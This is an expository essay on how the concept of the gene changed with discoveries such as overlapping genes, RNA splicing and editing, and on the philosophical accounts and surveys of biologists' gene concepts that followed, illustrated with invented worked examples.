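Bart Barrell, Gillian Air and Clyde Hutchison had found part of the explanation in 1976. Gene E, which the phage needs to burst its host, lies within gene D, whose protein helps assemble the coat. The cell reads the same bases in one frame to make the D protein and in another to make the E protein. Other researchers then found that gene B lies within gene A in the same way. The B and E proteins together contain about 200 amino acids. The remaining seven proteins need about 1,700 triplets, which fit on the circle with a little room left.

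An invented sequence of 15 bases shows how this works:

ATGCATGGCTTAAGC

A cell usually starts making a protein at the triplet ATG and stops at TAA or one of two other triplets. This sequence contains ATG twice, starting at the first and fifth bases.

| Start | Triplets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First base | ATG CAT GGC TTA AGC | Methionine, histidine, glycine, leucine, serine, and so on |
| Fifth base | ATG GCT TAA | Methionine, alanine, stop |

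The coding sequence for the second protein lies wholly within that for the first, as gene E lies within gene D. Nobody could tell from the amino acids alone that the two proteins come from the same DNA. The TAA that ends the second reading doesn't act as a stop signal in the first, because its bases are split between two triplets.

A mutation in such a stretch can affect one protein or both. If the ninth base changes from C to T, GGC becomes GGT in the first reading. Both triplets stand for glycine, so the first protein is unchanged. In the second reading, GCT becomes GTT, and valine replaces alanine. If the seventh base changes from G to A instead, serine replaces glycine in the first protein, and the second reading loses its starting triplet, so the cell cannot make the second protein. A mapmaker would have to list this mutation under both genes.

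The virus ΦX174 makes useful proteins from two reading frames of the same DNA, whereas a shifted frame in the experiments of Crick's group was the result of damage. Crick (1979), in *Split Genes and RNA Splicing*, attributed this to viruses being short of DNA, so that they benefit from making it code for more protein than it otherwise could. Researchers later found overlapping genes in other organisms too, although Crick's explanation had suggested that overlap was peculiar to small viruses. Some of these genes are read in different frames, and others lie on opposite strands of the double helix.

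The discovery of overlapping genes disproved the claim that genes never share bases, but it left the rule of one gene, one protein intact. D and E each code for one polypeptide, and each occupies an unbroken run of DNA. Biologists could keep their definition if they stopped picturing genes as separate beads on a string.

### Genes in pieces

The claim that a gene is continuous was still based on studies of bacteria and their phages. Two groups disproved it in 1977 while studying adenovirus 2, which infects human cells and uses their machinery to transcribe its DNA.

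In *Spliced segments at the 5' terminus of adenovirus 2 late mRNA* (1977), Berget, Moore and Sharp, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, purified the messenger RNA for hexon, the main protein of the adenovirus coat. They mixed it with viral DNA so that the RNA would pair with its matching strand. Paired and unpaired stretches look different under the electron microscope. If the gene was continuous, the messenger should have paired with the DNA from its front end onward. The team expected an unpaired tail at the back end, because human cells add a run of adenines there after transcription. They also found one at the front, about 160 bases long.

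A loose end might have had a dull explanation, and the team checked several:

- **Competition.** The second strand of DNA might have pushed the end of the RNA aside. They repeated the experiment with single-stranded DNA, and the tail was still there.
- **Weak pairing.** The harsh conditions used for microscopy might have pulled the end loose. Milder conditions made no difference.
- **Something other than RNA.** An enzyme that digests unpaired RNA removed the tails and left the paired stretch.

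So the front end of the messenger didn't match the DNA next to the rest of it. To find out what it did match, the team used a longer piece of single-stranded DNA that also included the region far in front of the hexon gene. This time the front end paired too, and the DNA between the paired stretches bulged out in three loops of about 1,010, 2,350 and 8,060 bases. The messenger was one continuous molecule, but its sequence came from four separate places on the viral DNA. On a map of that DNA numbered from 0 to 100, the three short pieces at the front end come from about 17, 20 and 27, and the main part comes from about 52 to 61.

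A group at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory found the same thing in a different way, described in *An amazing sequence arrangement at the 5' ends of adenovirus 2 messenger RNA* (Chow, Gelinas and colleagues, 1977). Richard Roberts and Richard Gelinas already knew that most of the virus's late messengers begin with the same 11 bases, which was odd if each came from its own stretch of DNA. Louise Chow and Thomas Broker, experts in electron microscopy, let a mixture of messengers pair with the viral DNA, then added single strands from known parts of the viral genome to see which would stick to the messengers' loose front ends. Strands from three places stuck, at 16.6, 19.6 and 26.6 on the map. The group recorded this in 170 molecules, representing eight different messengers, and the front section was the same in all of them. They also checked that these sequences do not occur elsewhere in the viral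 genome, because extra copies would have offered a simpler explanation.

The two groups' agreement is strong evidence because one used a single purified messenger RNA and the other a mixture, yet their map positions differ by less than the measurement error. Roberts and Sharp shared the 1993 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for the discovery, and many people have suggested that Chow deserved a share.

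The micrographs showed where the pieces of the messenger came from, but not how the cell joins them. Berget and colleagues proposed that the cell first makes one long transcript of the whole region, then joins the short pieces to the main part and discards the RNA in between, a process now called splicing. This fitted earlier observations that the nucleus contains long viral transcripts and that much of this RNA never leaves it. But an enzyme that skipped along the DNA while transcribing would have produced the same messenger. The micrographs also left open whether the sequence coding for the protein hexon was itself split. The three short pieces form a leader, which lies in front of the coding sequence, so the coding sequence could have been continuous.

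Work on chromosomal genes closed the second gap within two years. Crick's April 1979 review listed interruptions in the genes for haemoglobin, antibodies and ovalbumin, the main protein of egg white. Haemoglobin genes had two interruptions. The chicken's ovalbumin gene had seven, which together were at least three times as long as the parts that reach the messenger. Crick calculated that the average gene in a higher organism might contain more "nonsense than sense". He admitted that in September 1976 he had no idea that a typical gene might be in pieces.

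Crick also set out four ways in which a cell could get a continuous messenger RNA from a split gene. It could rearrange the DNA, skip parts of it during transcription, transcribe the pieces separately and join them, or transcribe everything and then cut the RNA. He judged that the evidence strongly favoured the last for most genes, and he found no evidence for the second or third. The first occurs in antibody genes. In the mouse, two stretches of DNA that lie far apart in the egg and sperm are much closer together in the cells that make the antibody. The animal therefore does not inherit the gene in the form that these cells use.

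In *Why genes in pieces?* (1978), Walter Gilbert, a molecular biologist at Harvard, gave the name "introns" to the segments that the cell removes from the RNA and "exons" to those that remain. He also wrote that the notion of the cistron "now must be replaced by that of a transcription unit", in which introns and exons alternate. Under this proposal, a gene is whatever DNA the cell transcribes in one go, including parts that contribute nothing to the protein.

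Gilbert and Susumu Tonegawa suggested that the division of genes into exons and introns could help new proteins evolve. If exons code for parts of proteins that fold and work by themselves, moving exons from one gene to another could combine those parts into new proteins. The move would not have to be precise, because a break anywhere in the surrounding introns would do. Gilbert supported the idea by noting that the middle exon of the globin gene codes for the part of the protein that holds the iron-containing haem group. The idea made the exon a candidate for a unit in its own right, smaller than a gene and perhaps older.

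Biologists quickly adopted Gilbert's two words, but not all of them defined a gene as the transcription unit. Crick used "gene" in a deliberately loose sense and explained in a note that any precise definition would be "premature". It was also uncertain how widely genes were split. Crick already knew of unsplit genes for histones, the proteins around which DNA winds, in sea urchins and fruit flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore goes too far when it describes all genes in eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) as split.

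Splicing by itself overturned only part of the old definition. Geneticists had to give up the idea that a gene is continuous and accept that the distance between two mutations on the map might include thousands of bases that do not code for the protein. But a gene with introns can still have one place on the chromosome, one messenger and one polypeptide. If every transcript could be spliced in only one way, a gene would still have had one product.

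### Several products from one locus

The virus SV40 has a region from which the cell makes at least two proteins. Both begin with the same 100 or so amino acids, but the rest depends on how the cell splices the transcript, a process called alternative splicing. A transcription unit, Gilbert's replacement for the cistron, therefore need not correspond to a single polypeptide.

Alternative splicing also made the new terms "intron" and "exon" less precise. Crick noted that a stretch of RNA may be part of an intron when the cell splices a transcript one way and part of an exon when the cell splices it another way. Whether a piece of DNA is an exon therefore depends on which messenger RNA a biologist is considering.

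Biologists have found alternative splicing in most human genes, although Crick expected genes that make two proteins to be rare outside viruses. His argument was reasonable. Chromosomes have DNA to spare, so if a chromosomal gene began to make two proteins, evolution would probably duplicate it, and each copy would specialise in one. Duplicated genes that later specialised are also common, but alternative splicing is so widespread that saving DNA cannot be the only reason one gene makes two proteins.

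The two SV40 proteins share much of their sequence, so a biologist could call them versions of one product and keep a relaxed form of the rule of one gene, one protein. The mammalian locus INK4a does not allow this, because Gerstein and colleagues report that it codes for two proteins with no sequence in common. Dawn Quelle and her colleagues described these proteins in 1995. Their messenger RNAs start with different first exons and then share the second exon. The first exons set different reading frames for the shared exon, so the ribosome translates the same bases into different amino acids. INK4a thus combines splicing with the kind of overlap found in ΦX174, even though mammals have no shortage of DNA. Both proteins help prevent tumours, but they act on different targets in the cell.

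INK4a may be one gene with two products or two genes that share an exon, and the classical test does not settle which. Mutations in the two first exons each remove a different protein, so they should compensate for each other and count as being in different genes. A deletion of the shared exon removes both proteins, so it would not compensate for either mutation. The same contradiction arises in the lac operon, except that in INK4a the shared part is coding DNA. A physician who finds the shared exon missing in a tumour can't attribute the effect to the loss of one protein without further evidence.

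Two more discoveries complicated the link between a product and a place on the chromosome. Ordinary splicing joins exons from one transcript, but trans-splicing joins RNA from separate transcripts, which may come from the same gene, from the opposite strand of the DNA, or even from another chromosome. Sometimes the two transcripts are identical, and the resulting messenger RNA contains the same exon twice. Graveley (2014) notes in *The Making of an mRNA*, an annotated reprint of the Cold Spring Harbor paper, that some transcripts of the roundworm *C. elegans* contain several genes, and that the worm uses trans-splicing to divide them into separate messenger RNAs. When a protein's exons come from two chromosomes, its gene has no single location.

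RNA editing weakened the link between DNA sequence and protein. After transcription, enzymes change individual bases in the RNA. If an enzyme changes the C in CAA, which codes for glutamine, to U, the result is UAA, a stop signal, and the ribosome ends the protein chain there. Because the DNA still reads CAA, a biologist who translated it with the standard genetic code would predict a longer protein than the one the cell makes. To predict the amino acid sequence correctly, the biologist would also need to know how the cell's enzymes edit the RNA.

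Biologists didn't know at first how widespread these mechanisms were, and the mechanisms differ considerably in how much they undermine the old definition. Biologists could treat trans-splicing and RNA editing as exceptions in many organisms, but not alternative splicing, because it affects how they count the genes in any region.

### Counting genes at one locus

An invented example shows what difference the definition of a gene makes. A locus has seven exons, numbered in order along the chromosome, and the cell makes four messenger RNAs from it. Exons 1 and 2 are leaders, which the ribosome does not translate.

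| Messenger | Exons | Protein |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 3, 4 | P |
| b | 2, 3, 4 | P |
| c | 2, 7 | Q |
| d | 5, 6 | R |

If we count one gene for each finished transcript, there are four genes. Messengers a and b count separately, even though they lead to the same protein.

The old rule of one gene for each protein gives three genes, but the genes for P and Q then share exon 2. That exon is the leader for P in messenger b and the leader for Q in messenger c.

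A third rule puts two transcripts in the same gene if they share an exon. Messengers a and b share exons 3 and 4, and b and c share exon 2, so all three belong to one gene, although a and c have no exon in common and are linked only through b. Messenger d shares no exon with the others, so it forms a gene of its own, even though its exons lie inside an intron of c. This rule counts two genes.

Gerstein and colleagues report that Ensembl, a public database of genomes, once used the third rule. It defined a gene as "a set of connected transcripts", where connected meant sharing one exon. The definition was for the Gene Sweepstake, a pool in which scientists bet on the number of human genes, and the organisers needed a rule to decide who had won. The company Celera, which sequenced a human genome at the same time as the public project, defined a gene as "a locus of co-transcribed exons". Celera's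 rule could reduce the count here to one, because the cell makes messenger c by transcribing everything from exon 2 to exon 7, including exons 5 and 6 if they are on the same strand.

New data can also change the counts differently. Suppose a laboratory finds a rare fifth messenger that joins exons 4, 5 and 6 and encodes a new protein, S. The count by transcript rises from four to five and the count by protein from three to four, but the count under the shared-exon rule falls from two to one, because the new messenger connects d with the others. Biologists have found real transcripts that run from one gene into the next like this.

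## Which gene concepts are in use today, and what is each for?

In 2006 the philosophers Griffiths and Stotz argued in *Genes in the Postgenomic Era* that different tasks require different concepts of the gene. A plant breeder uses the instrumental gene to predict which crosses will give resistant plants, a database curator uses the nominal gene to label a stretch of DNA, and a biochemist uses the postgenomic gene to work out which DNA the parts of a protein come from. In their account, new discoveries led biologists to form new concepts, but the older ones often remained the best way to handle the phenomena that had inspired them. A stretch of DNA may therefore be a gene in one legitimate sense and not in another.

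### Genes that predict traits

The instrumental gene is the classical gene. Geneticists still identify it by a difference between organisms that follows Mendel's ratios in crosses or family trees. Griffiths and Stotz compare it to a centre of mass, which physicists use to calculate how a body will move without supposing that any special object lies at that point.

Waters (1994), in *Genes Made Molecular*, based his account of the classical gene on the one causal claim that early geneticists could defend, that a difference in a gene causes a difference in a trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* calls this the "difference principle" and illustrates it with a cross by Morgan's collaborators between red-eyed female flies and purple-eyed males. All the offspring had red eyes because purple is recessive, an explanation that does not depend on what the gene is made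 of or how flies make pigment.

It also doesn't make the normal allele a gene for red eyes in any stronger sense. As the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg pointed out, production of the red pigment starts from many genes and follows several branching pathways. No single gene produces the colour, although a change in one can spoil it.

Animal and plant breeders, medical geneticists, population geneticists and quantitative geneticists all rely on the instrumental gene. Quantitative geneticists study traits that vary continuously, such as height, and R. A. Fisher showed in 1918 that the statistics of such traits fit Mendel's scheme. Molecular biologists also use the instrumental gene as a starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marcel Weber found that fly researchers often locate a gene by the trait it alters, then clone the DNA and study it by molecular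 methods.

The DNA that researchers link to a trait need not code for anything. When they report a gene for a psychiatric disorder on some part of a chromosome, they may be predicting that a coding sequence will be found there, or claiming only that something there makes a heritable difference to the disorder. If later work finds a regulatory stretch and no coding sequence, the prediction was wrong but the more modest claim is still correct. Griffiths and Stotz therefore don't think such a result is necessarily a criticism of the original study.

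This flexibility has drawbacks. A cross can't reveal a gene if every fly in the population has the same allele of it. When the ratios don't come out as predicted, geneticists can keep the scheme by invoking "penetrance", the share of carriers who show the trait at all, or "expressivity", how strongly they show it. Griffiths and Stotz call these fudge factors. They allow good predictions but don't explain why one carrier falls ill and another does not.

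Evolutionary biologists use a broader version of the same concept. The American biologist George Williams defined a gene in 1966 as "that which segregates and recombines with appreciable frequency". Such a gene is a piece of chromosome short enough to survive many rounds of crossing over, so that natural selection can act on it as a unit. Crossing over can occur between any two bases, so a piece is a unit only to some degree. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent objected in 1977 that biologists should not ignore molecular knowledge when defining the gene. Richard Dawkins replied that the Mendelian gene had filled several roles and that the unit of function is not always the unit of evolution. This is a good reply, because selection can act on noncoding regulatory DNA, and a theory limited to coding sequences would miss the change. But Dawkins also counted an arbitrarily chosen run of bases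 as a gene, even one that spans the border between two cistrons, and Griffiths and Stotz think this goes too far.

### Genes in a database

Researchers who compare genomes need to know that they are talking about the same DNA. For this they use what the philosopher Richard Burian called nominal genes, sequences that curators have annotated as genes and that other biologists accept as genes. Most formal gene names, such as *sonic hedgehog*, refer to nominal genes, so two laboratories that use the same name can check that they mean the same bases.

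Curators and their software look for features that accepted genes have. A good candidate has an open reading frame (a stretch that runs from a start triplet to a stop triplet), a promoter, and transcripts that do not differ too much in function. Thomas Fogle, a biologist who has studied this practice, argues that a sequence counts as a gene if it is similar enough to this stereotype, and that there is no stricter definition. Curators also weight the features differently on different occasions. They may list a single gene when a cell makes one product from scattered pieces of DNA, overlooking the scattering. If a cell transcribes a gene together with a neighbouring pseudogene (a gene-like sequence that yields no product by itself), they may overlook the joint product and keep the two sequences separate.

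The number of products is also only loosely related to the number of genes. If a cell makes two similar proteins from overlapping DNA, biologists usually record one gene with alternative splicing. If the proteins are very different, they record two overlapping genes, but there is no fixed threshold for how different the proteins must be.

Fogle criticises the stereotype because it hides how much the DNA that performs a given function can vary, and how varied the functions of a given piece of DNA can be. Burian is more favourable and stresses the value of a shared collection of named sequences. These views are compatible, because such a collection can be useful without a theory behind it, but its users can go wrong if they treat an entry as a discovery about how the genome works. For example, a biologist who finds similar genes in two species may infer that the genes have the same function.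 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that such inferences are often unjustified because gene expression is complex.

### Genes traced back from their products

Biologists who use the third concept, the postgenomic gene, work in the opposite direction, from a protein or functional RNA back to the DNA segments the cell used together as its template, wherever those segments lie. Griffiths and Stotz describe these genes as "things an organism can do with its genome". They call them postgenomic because the mass of sequence data from genome projects, and the software for analysing it, made complicated cases easier to study.

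Griffiths and Stotz's *Gene* gives an example from wheat. The gene *nad1* codes for a polypeptide of 325 amino acids, part of an enzyme that the plant needs for respiration. Its DNA is in the mitochondria, the structures in which a cell releases energy from food. The coding sequence is split into five segments, spread over at least 40,000 bases with unrelated coding sequences between them. To make the messenger RNA, the cell has to:

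1. transcribe the segments in four separate pieces of RNA, one of which contains two segments;
2. join those two segments by ordinary splicing;
3. join the pieces to one another by trans-splicing, which takes three joins;
4. change a C to a U, without which the message has no start triplet.

One of the introns contains the coding sequence for a different enzyme. In mammals, by contrast, the sequence for the corresponding polypeptide is unbroken.

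A search of the wheat DNA for a single open reading frame would miss *nad1*, because the complete frame exists only in the RNA, after the cell has joined and edited the pieces. A biologist who already has the finished messenger RNA can trace each segment to its source, which helps anyone who wants to detect a molecule, change it or block its production. Griffiths and Stotz add that for these purposes it hardly matters whether the segments together should be called a gene.

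The concept offers little help to someone with a new genome and no list of its products. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it provides no general procedure for finding genes, and even in complicated cases researchers tend to start from the nominal gene. The philosopher Tudor Baetu has argued that genome researchers instead handle alternative splicing by adding splicing signals and similar features to their description of the sequence. If he is right, they can keep a structural definition longer than Griffiths and Stotz suggest. The wheat gene is a hard case for any such definition, but one extreme case does not show how often researchers have to work without a structural definition.

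### What is a "gene for" a trait?

The philosopher Lenny Moss distinguishes two gene concepts, Gene-P and Gene-D, in *The Meanings of the Gene and the Future of the Phenotype* (2008). He argues that each is sound separately. Journalists often write about "the gene for" a disease, as if a stretch of DNA contained the instructions for it, and Moss argues that this way of speaking combines the two concepts.

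A Gene-P is a gene defined by the trait it predicts. The P stands for "preformationist", after the old doctrine that an organism's traits are already present in the germ. A clinician who tells a couple that they both carry the gene for cystic fibrosis speaks as though parents handed on the disease itself. Moss accepts this as a shortcut for making predictions, but points out that it doesn't specify the DNA sequence. The parents pass on the lack of a normal sequence, and a sequence can be missing or damaged in many ways. When he wrote, researchers had documented more than 900 variants that could each count as the gene for cystic fibrosis. A test for some of them cannot exclude the rest. Blue eyes are similar, in his account, because the parents transmit the lack of a resource for making brown pigment.

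A Gene-D (D for "developmental resource") is a gene defined by its sequence, as a template from which a cell makes RNA. The definition doesn't specify a trait, because the effect depends on what the cell does with the product. Moss's main example is the gene for NCAM, a protein on the surface of nerve cells that helps them stick to one another. The gene has 19 exons, and mammals make hundreds of versions of the protein from it by splicing. The largest versions, which include the part that exon 18 encodes, help stabilise the connections between nerve cells. In the embryo, most NCAM lacks that part and has long chains of sugar attached, and this form is associated with making new connections. One gene thus contributes to opposite outcomes, and not only through splicing, since the cell adds the sugar chains to the finished protein.

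Gene-deletion experiments support the same conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deleting a gene often fails to have the expected effect on development, because the gene's product belongs to a large network that can work without it.

Moss then turns to people who merge the two concepts. They take the power to predict a trait from Gene-P and a definite sequence of bases from Gene-D, and infer that the molecule's sequence specifies the trait, although neither concept supports that conclusion. This is how people come to describe DNA as a blueprint or a program.

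People with Marfan syndrome are often tall, with long limbs and fingers, and they risk a dangerous widening of the aorta. Moss counts at least 150 mutations that can cause the syndrome, all in the gene for fibrillin-1, a connective tissue protein. Doctors can use any of them to predict it, so each can serve as a Gene-P. These features develop when connective tissue does not incorporate fibrillin properly, so a damaged copy of the gene does not contain instructions for growing tall, and the normal gene is not a gene for being short. According to Moss, other disturbances in how the body makes or assembles fibrillin can lead to the same features in someone whose fibrillin gene is normal.

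The same applies to *BRCA1*, the best-known "gene for breast cancer". Certain mutations in it greatly raise a woman's risk, but the normal protein is present in tissues throughout the body, where its tasks include DNA repair, and has no special connection with the breast. To explain why the mutations cause breast cancer in particular, researchers have to study breast cells as well as the gene. Moss suggests that the protein has an unusual place in the network of proteins in those cells, but calls this idea speculative.

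His argument against the blueprint is convincing for these cases, but his claim that a Gene-P has no definite sequence is too broad. The sickle-cell allele, for instance, is a specific change to one base in a haemoglobin gene, so a doctor can identify it by sequence and use it to predict disease. That does not mean the base contains the instructions for anaemia.

Critics have mostly accepted that the two senses differ but have questioned Moss's history of them. Kaplan (2003), reviewing *What Genes Can't Do*, where Moss first set out the distinction at length, doubts that researchers ever kept Gene-P so separate. Morgan's group hoped that the genes they found in crosses would lead them to understand development and evolution. Researchers who later studied the fly gene *period* were looking, from early on, for its biological meaning and not just for a correlation that held in one laboratory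 population. Kaplan concludes that some talk of a "gene for" a trait fits neither of Moss's concepts. When discussing evolution, a biologist may mean that selection has favoured the gene because of its effect on the trait. This claim about the gene's past does not require the gene to contain a plan of the trait.

Love (2006), in *Looking Beyond Gene Concepts*, is more sympathetic. He argues that critics who attack only the distinction miss the main thesis of Moss's book, that genes are not the sole source of order in living things. But he observes that Moss relies on a few works by historians rather than on primary sources, and never explains what a "concept" is or how to tell one from another.

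That omission affects how many gene concepts there are. Griffiths and Stotz roughly equate Gene-P with their instrumental gene, but they divide Gene-D into the nominal and the postgenomic gene. Moss replied that these are two perspectives on Gene-D, corresponding to two directions of research. Some biologists start from a known trait and look for the DNA behind it, while others start from a sequence and try to learn how the organism uses it. Whether Gene-D is one concept or two depends on how much a difference in method should count.

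### One molecular concept at several stages

Waters thinks that molecular biologists have a single gene concept. In his view, a gene is always a gene for a linear sequence in some product that a cell makes in some context. People who seem to disagree about what a gene is may have different products in mind, because a cell makes several in succession as it expresses a stretch of DNA.

In an invented example, a cell transcribes 1,000 bases of DNA and splices out an intron that runs from base 201 to base 700. The start triplet begins at base 51, and the stop triplet occupies bases 848 to 850. The example ignores the extra bases that cells add to the ends of a messenger RNA.

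| Product | DNA that corresponds to it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First transcript | 1–1,000 | 1,000 bases |
| Messenger RNA | 1–200 and 701–1,000 | 500 bases |
| Polypeptide of 99 amino acids | 51–200 and 701–847 | 297 bases |

A biologist who studies transcription will say that a mutation at base 400 is in the gene, while a protein chemist will say it is not. On Waters's account both are right, and they can resolve the disagreement by naming the product each has in mind. The account also applies easily to overlapping genes such as D and E in the phage ΦX174, since each is the gene for a different protein.

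Griffiths and Stotz found some support for this in how biologists use the word "exon". In early 2005 they collected 26 definitions from the web. Sixteen limited exons to DNA that codes for protein, five also allowed untranslated parts of the messenger RNA, and five were unclear. They explain the variation as Waters would, saying that the older definition suited biologists interested in proteins and the newer one spread as more of them began to study RNA for its own sake.

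Alternative splicing is a harder test. Suppose that nerve cells cut the same transcript 30 bases later, so that the second exon begins at base 731 and the polypeptide has 89 amino acids instead of 99. Waters's formula still gives a definite answer once he specifies the context: in nerve cells, the gene for the polypeptide consists of bases 51 to 200 and 731 to 847. But he also claims that DNA has a special role in determining a product's sequence, because different polypeptides result from differences in the DNA that the cell expresses. Griffiths and Stotz object that the DNA is the same in both kinds of cell, and that the proteins and RNAs that control splicing help determine the sequence.

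This objection is stronger against Waters's view of causes than against his definition. He could answer that the two polypeptides do come from different sets of bases, regardless of what selected those bases. RNA editing is a bigger problem for the definition, because an edited product, such as the *nad1* messenger RNA in wheat, does not match the DNA base for base.

Another problem is that biologists do not use a separate gene name for each product. Under Waters's formula, the long and short polypeptides correspond to different sets of bases, yet a curator would record one gene with two forms. The formula identifies the DNA behind a given product but does not explain why biologists group some products under one gene and divide others between two genes.

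Even without these difficulties, Waters's account would unify only part of biology. He explains the classical gene separately, in terms of differences between organisms, and a difference that affects the outcome of a cross may lie in DNA that is not a template for any product.

### A distant enhancer under each concept

Griffiths and Stotz use enhancers to make this point. In an invented case, a breeder has a strain of mice with short tails, a recessive trait caused by a mutation in an enhancer of a distant gene, *T*. The enhancer lies inside an intron of another gene, *N*, which has nothing to do with tails. The mutation leaves the proteins of both genes unchanged.

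| Concept | Is the enhancer a gene? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental gene, Gene-P | Yes | The breeder can locate it by crosses and use it to predict short tails. |
| Evolutionary gene | Yes, to a degree | Selection can act on it, and crossing over can separate it from *T*. |
| Nominal gene | No | It has no open reading frame or product of its own. Curators list only *T* and *N*. |
| Postgenomic gene | No | The cell does not use it as a template for either protein. |
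| Gene-D | Only as part of *N* | The cell copies it into RNA along with the rest of the intron. |
| Waters's molecular gene | Only as part of the gene for *N*'s first transcript | It matches no part of either finished messenger or either protein. |

If the breeder sequences only the coding parts of *T*, they will not find the mutation. If they sequence the whole region and look up the mutation in a database, the database will place it in *N*, and a colleague might reasonably start studying the wrong protein. The crosses and the database are both accurate, but the crosses located an instrumental gene, while the database lists nominal genes. The breeder needs another experiment to connect the mutation with tails, such as measuring how much RNA the mice make from *T*.

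## Do working biologists disagree about what a gene is?

Philosophers worked out most of these gene concepts from what they knew of the field. Stotz (2009) argues in *Philosophy in the trenches* that a philosopher who works closely with a few scientists learns a great deal, but may mistake their way of speaking for that of biology as a whole. Different philosophers then offer rival accounts, each based on its author's sense of what biologists mean. Karola Stotz and Paul Griffiths therefore turned some of the accounts into predictions about how biologists would answer a questionnaire. For example, if Moss is right about Gene-P and Gene-D, one might expect plant breeders to favour different answers from developmental biologists.

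Stotz and Griffiths ran one study in Australia in 1999 and 2000 and began a second at the University of Pittsburgh in 2002. They explain in *Genes* (2004) that they wanted to map the variation in the gene concept and explore its causes and effects, not find the correct definition.

### The Sydney questionnaire

*How Biologists Conceptualize Genes* (Stotz, Griffiths and Knight, 2004) reports the Australian study, a survey of biological scientists at the University of Sydney. Respondents gave their current field and, separately, the field they had trained in, from choices that included oncology, protein biochemistry, ecology and plant breeding. The researchers could then test whether a geneticist who had moved into biochemistry still thought like a geneticist. They combined such answers to define the groups to compare, and put the definitions and raw data in a public archive.

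An annotated copy of the questionnaire (Stotz 1999, in *Representing the Role of Genes in Development*) gives the concept that each answer stood for. Five of the six questions were multiple choice. They asked what a gene is (once briefly and once at length), what its biological function is, what makes two genes homologous, and what use the gene concept has in research. Answers to the brief question included whatever makes the difference between two phenotypes (Gene-P), a resource for development (Gene-D), a carrier of heritable information, and a nucleic acid sequence with a characteristic structure or function. The longer list included Williams's evolutionary definition and the official definition of the US National Human Genome Research Institute, a stretch of DNA that codes for a particular protein.

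Respondents marked every answer they agreed with and then chose the best one. This matters because people can use a word differently without disagreeing. Suppose a plant breeder and a protein chemist both accept that a gene makes the difference between two phenotypes and that it is a sequence with a characteristic function, but the breeder chooses the first answer as the best and the chemist chooses the second. They differ only in emphasis. If the chemist had left the first answer unmarked, that would be some evidence of a real disagreement.

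The researchers could also check for consistency, because several questions included the same concept among their answers. Gene-P appeared again in the views that a gene's function is to cause or determine a phenotypic outcome and that the gene concept is useful for predicting one. A biologist who really thinks in terms of Gene-P should choose it more than once.

The sixth question was less direct. It listed 22 pairs of DNA sequences and asked which pairs were two copies of the same gene.

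| Pair | What the answer tests |
|---|---|
| Identical transcription units at the same place on paired chromosomes | Nothing in dispute. This pair was a control. |
| Identical stretches of DNA that begin and end at arbitrary points | Whether any stretch can be a gene, as Williams and Dawkins proposed |
| Identical transcription units with different promoters and different levels of transcription | Whether the amount of product matters |
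| Identical transcription units that give different polypeptides, because mitochondria use a slightly different genetic code from the nucleus | Whether the bases matter more than the amino acids |
| Identical transcription units that evolved independently in different groups of organisms | Whether two copies of a gene must have a common ancestor |

A question like this can reveal a rule that the respondent has never put into words. For example, a biologist might choose the definition that mentions a particular protein, but then say that the two sequences in the fourth row are the same gene even though they produce different polypeptides. In practice, this biologist identifies genes by their bases.

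Stotz, Griffiths and Knight concluded that the results gave "tentative support for some hypotheses" about conceptual differences between fields. The word "some" suggests that other predicted differences did not appear. Five years later Stotz described the same study more confidently, writing that the analysis "reveals the prevalence of particular gene concepts" in different fields. The earlier conclusion is more reliable, since all the respondents came from one university and a survey of this kind can easily produce differences by chance.

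Suppose, for example, that 12 of 20 geneticists (60 per cent) and 8 of 20 biochemists (40 per cent) choose a certain answer. Even if half of all the scientists in each field favoured that answer, samples of this size would show a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about 27 per cent of the time. Comparing many items also produces more differences by chance. The survey had 58 usable items, made up of 37 multiple-choice answers (not counting "other") and 21 pairs (a typing error had made another pair meaningless). A researcher who compared two fields on all 58 items at the customary 5 per cent significance threshold should expect about three significant differences even if the fields did not differ.

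The wording of some items also makes the answers hard to interpret. The researchers used one pair of alleles, with different sequences but the same effect on the phenotype, to test whether respondents define a gene by that effect. But geneticists ordinarily call any two alleles versions of the same gene, whatever their effects, so a respondent could say yes without considering the phenotype. Another could say no because they took "two copies of the same gene" to mean two copies of the same allele.

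The answers representing Gene-D had a different problem. One described genes as providing a developmental resource "on a par with" epigenetic and environmental resources. A biologist could accept Moss's definition and still reject this answer because they think DNA matters more than the other resources. The researchers would then underestimate how many biologists use Gene-D.

### One gene or several?

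For the second study, Stotz and Griffiths involved the people whose ideas they were testing. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Representing Genes*, they planned to agree with leading researchers on which claims to test, and how, before collecting any data. Philosophers who accept a test in advance will find it harder to say afterwards that it misrepresented their views. Participants at a workshop in January 2003 discussed hard cases, kinds of biologists and the "conflation" of gene concepts. The project's members included Moss, Waters, Burian and Fogle.

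The first part of the new questionnaire imitated the work of a database curator. Biologists saw diagrams and descriptions of real cases in which a cell transcribes its DNA in an unusual way, and judged whether each case involved one gene or several. The researchers chose cases that could be compared in pairs, so that a different answer within a pair would suggest which feature had changed the biologists' judgment.

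Stotz describes one such pair, from a fruit fly locus called *mod(mdg4)*. The cell makes the larger part of a messenger RNA from a stretch of DNA that looks like a conventional gene. The last part comes in several versions, which the cell makes from short stretches of DNA some distance away on the chromosome and attaches by trans-splicing. In one case the short stretch is on the same strand of the double helix as the DNA for the larger part, while in the other it is on the opposite strand, so the cell reads it in the opposite direction. The molecular mechanism is the same in both.

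Most biologists judged the first case to be one gene and the second to be several genes that cooperate to make one product. Stotz gives no percentages in her 2009 account, so the majorities may have been large or small. The difference is still informative, because a rule based on the number of products or on how the cell joins the pieces would have given the same answer in both cases.

Stotz attributes the result to the stereotype that Fogle described. A single gene with parts that run in opposite directions looks so unlike textbook genes that biologists divide it into more familiar pieces. She concludes that whether something is one gene or two is "as much a psychological as a biological matter".

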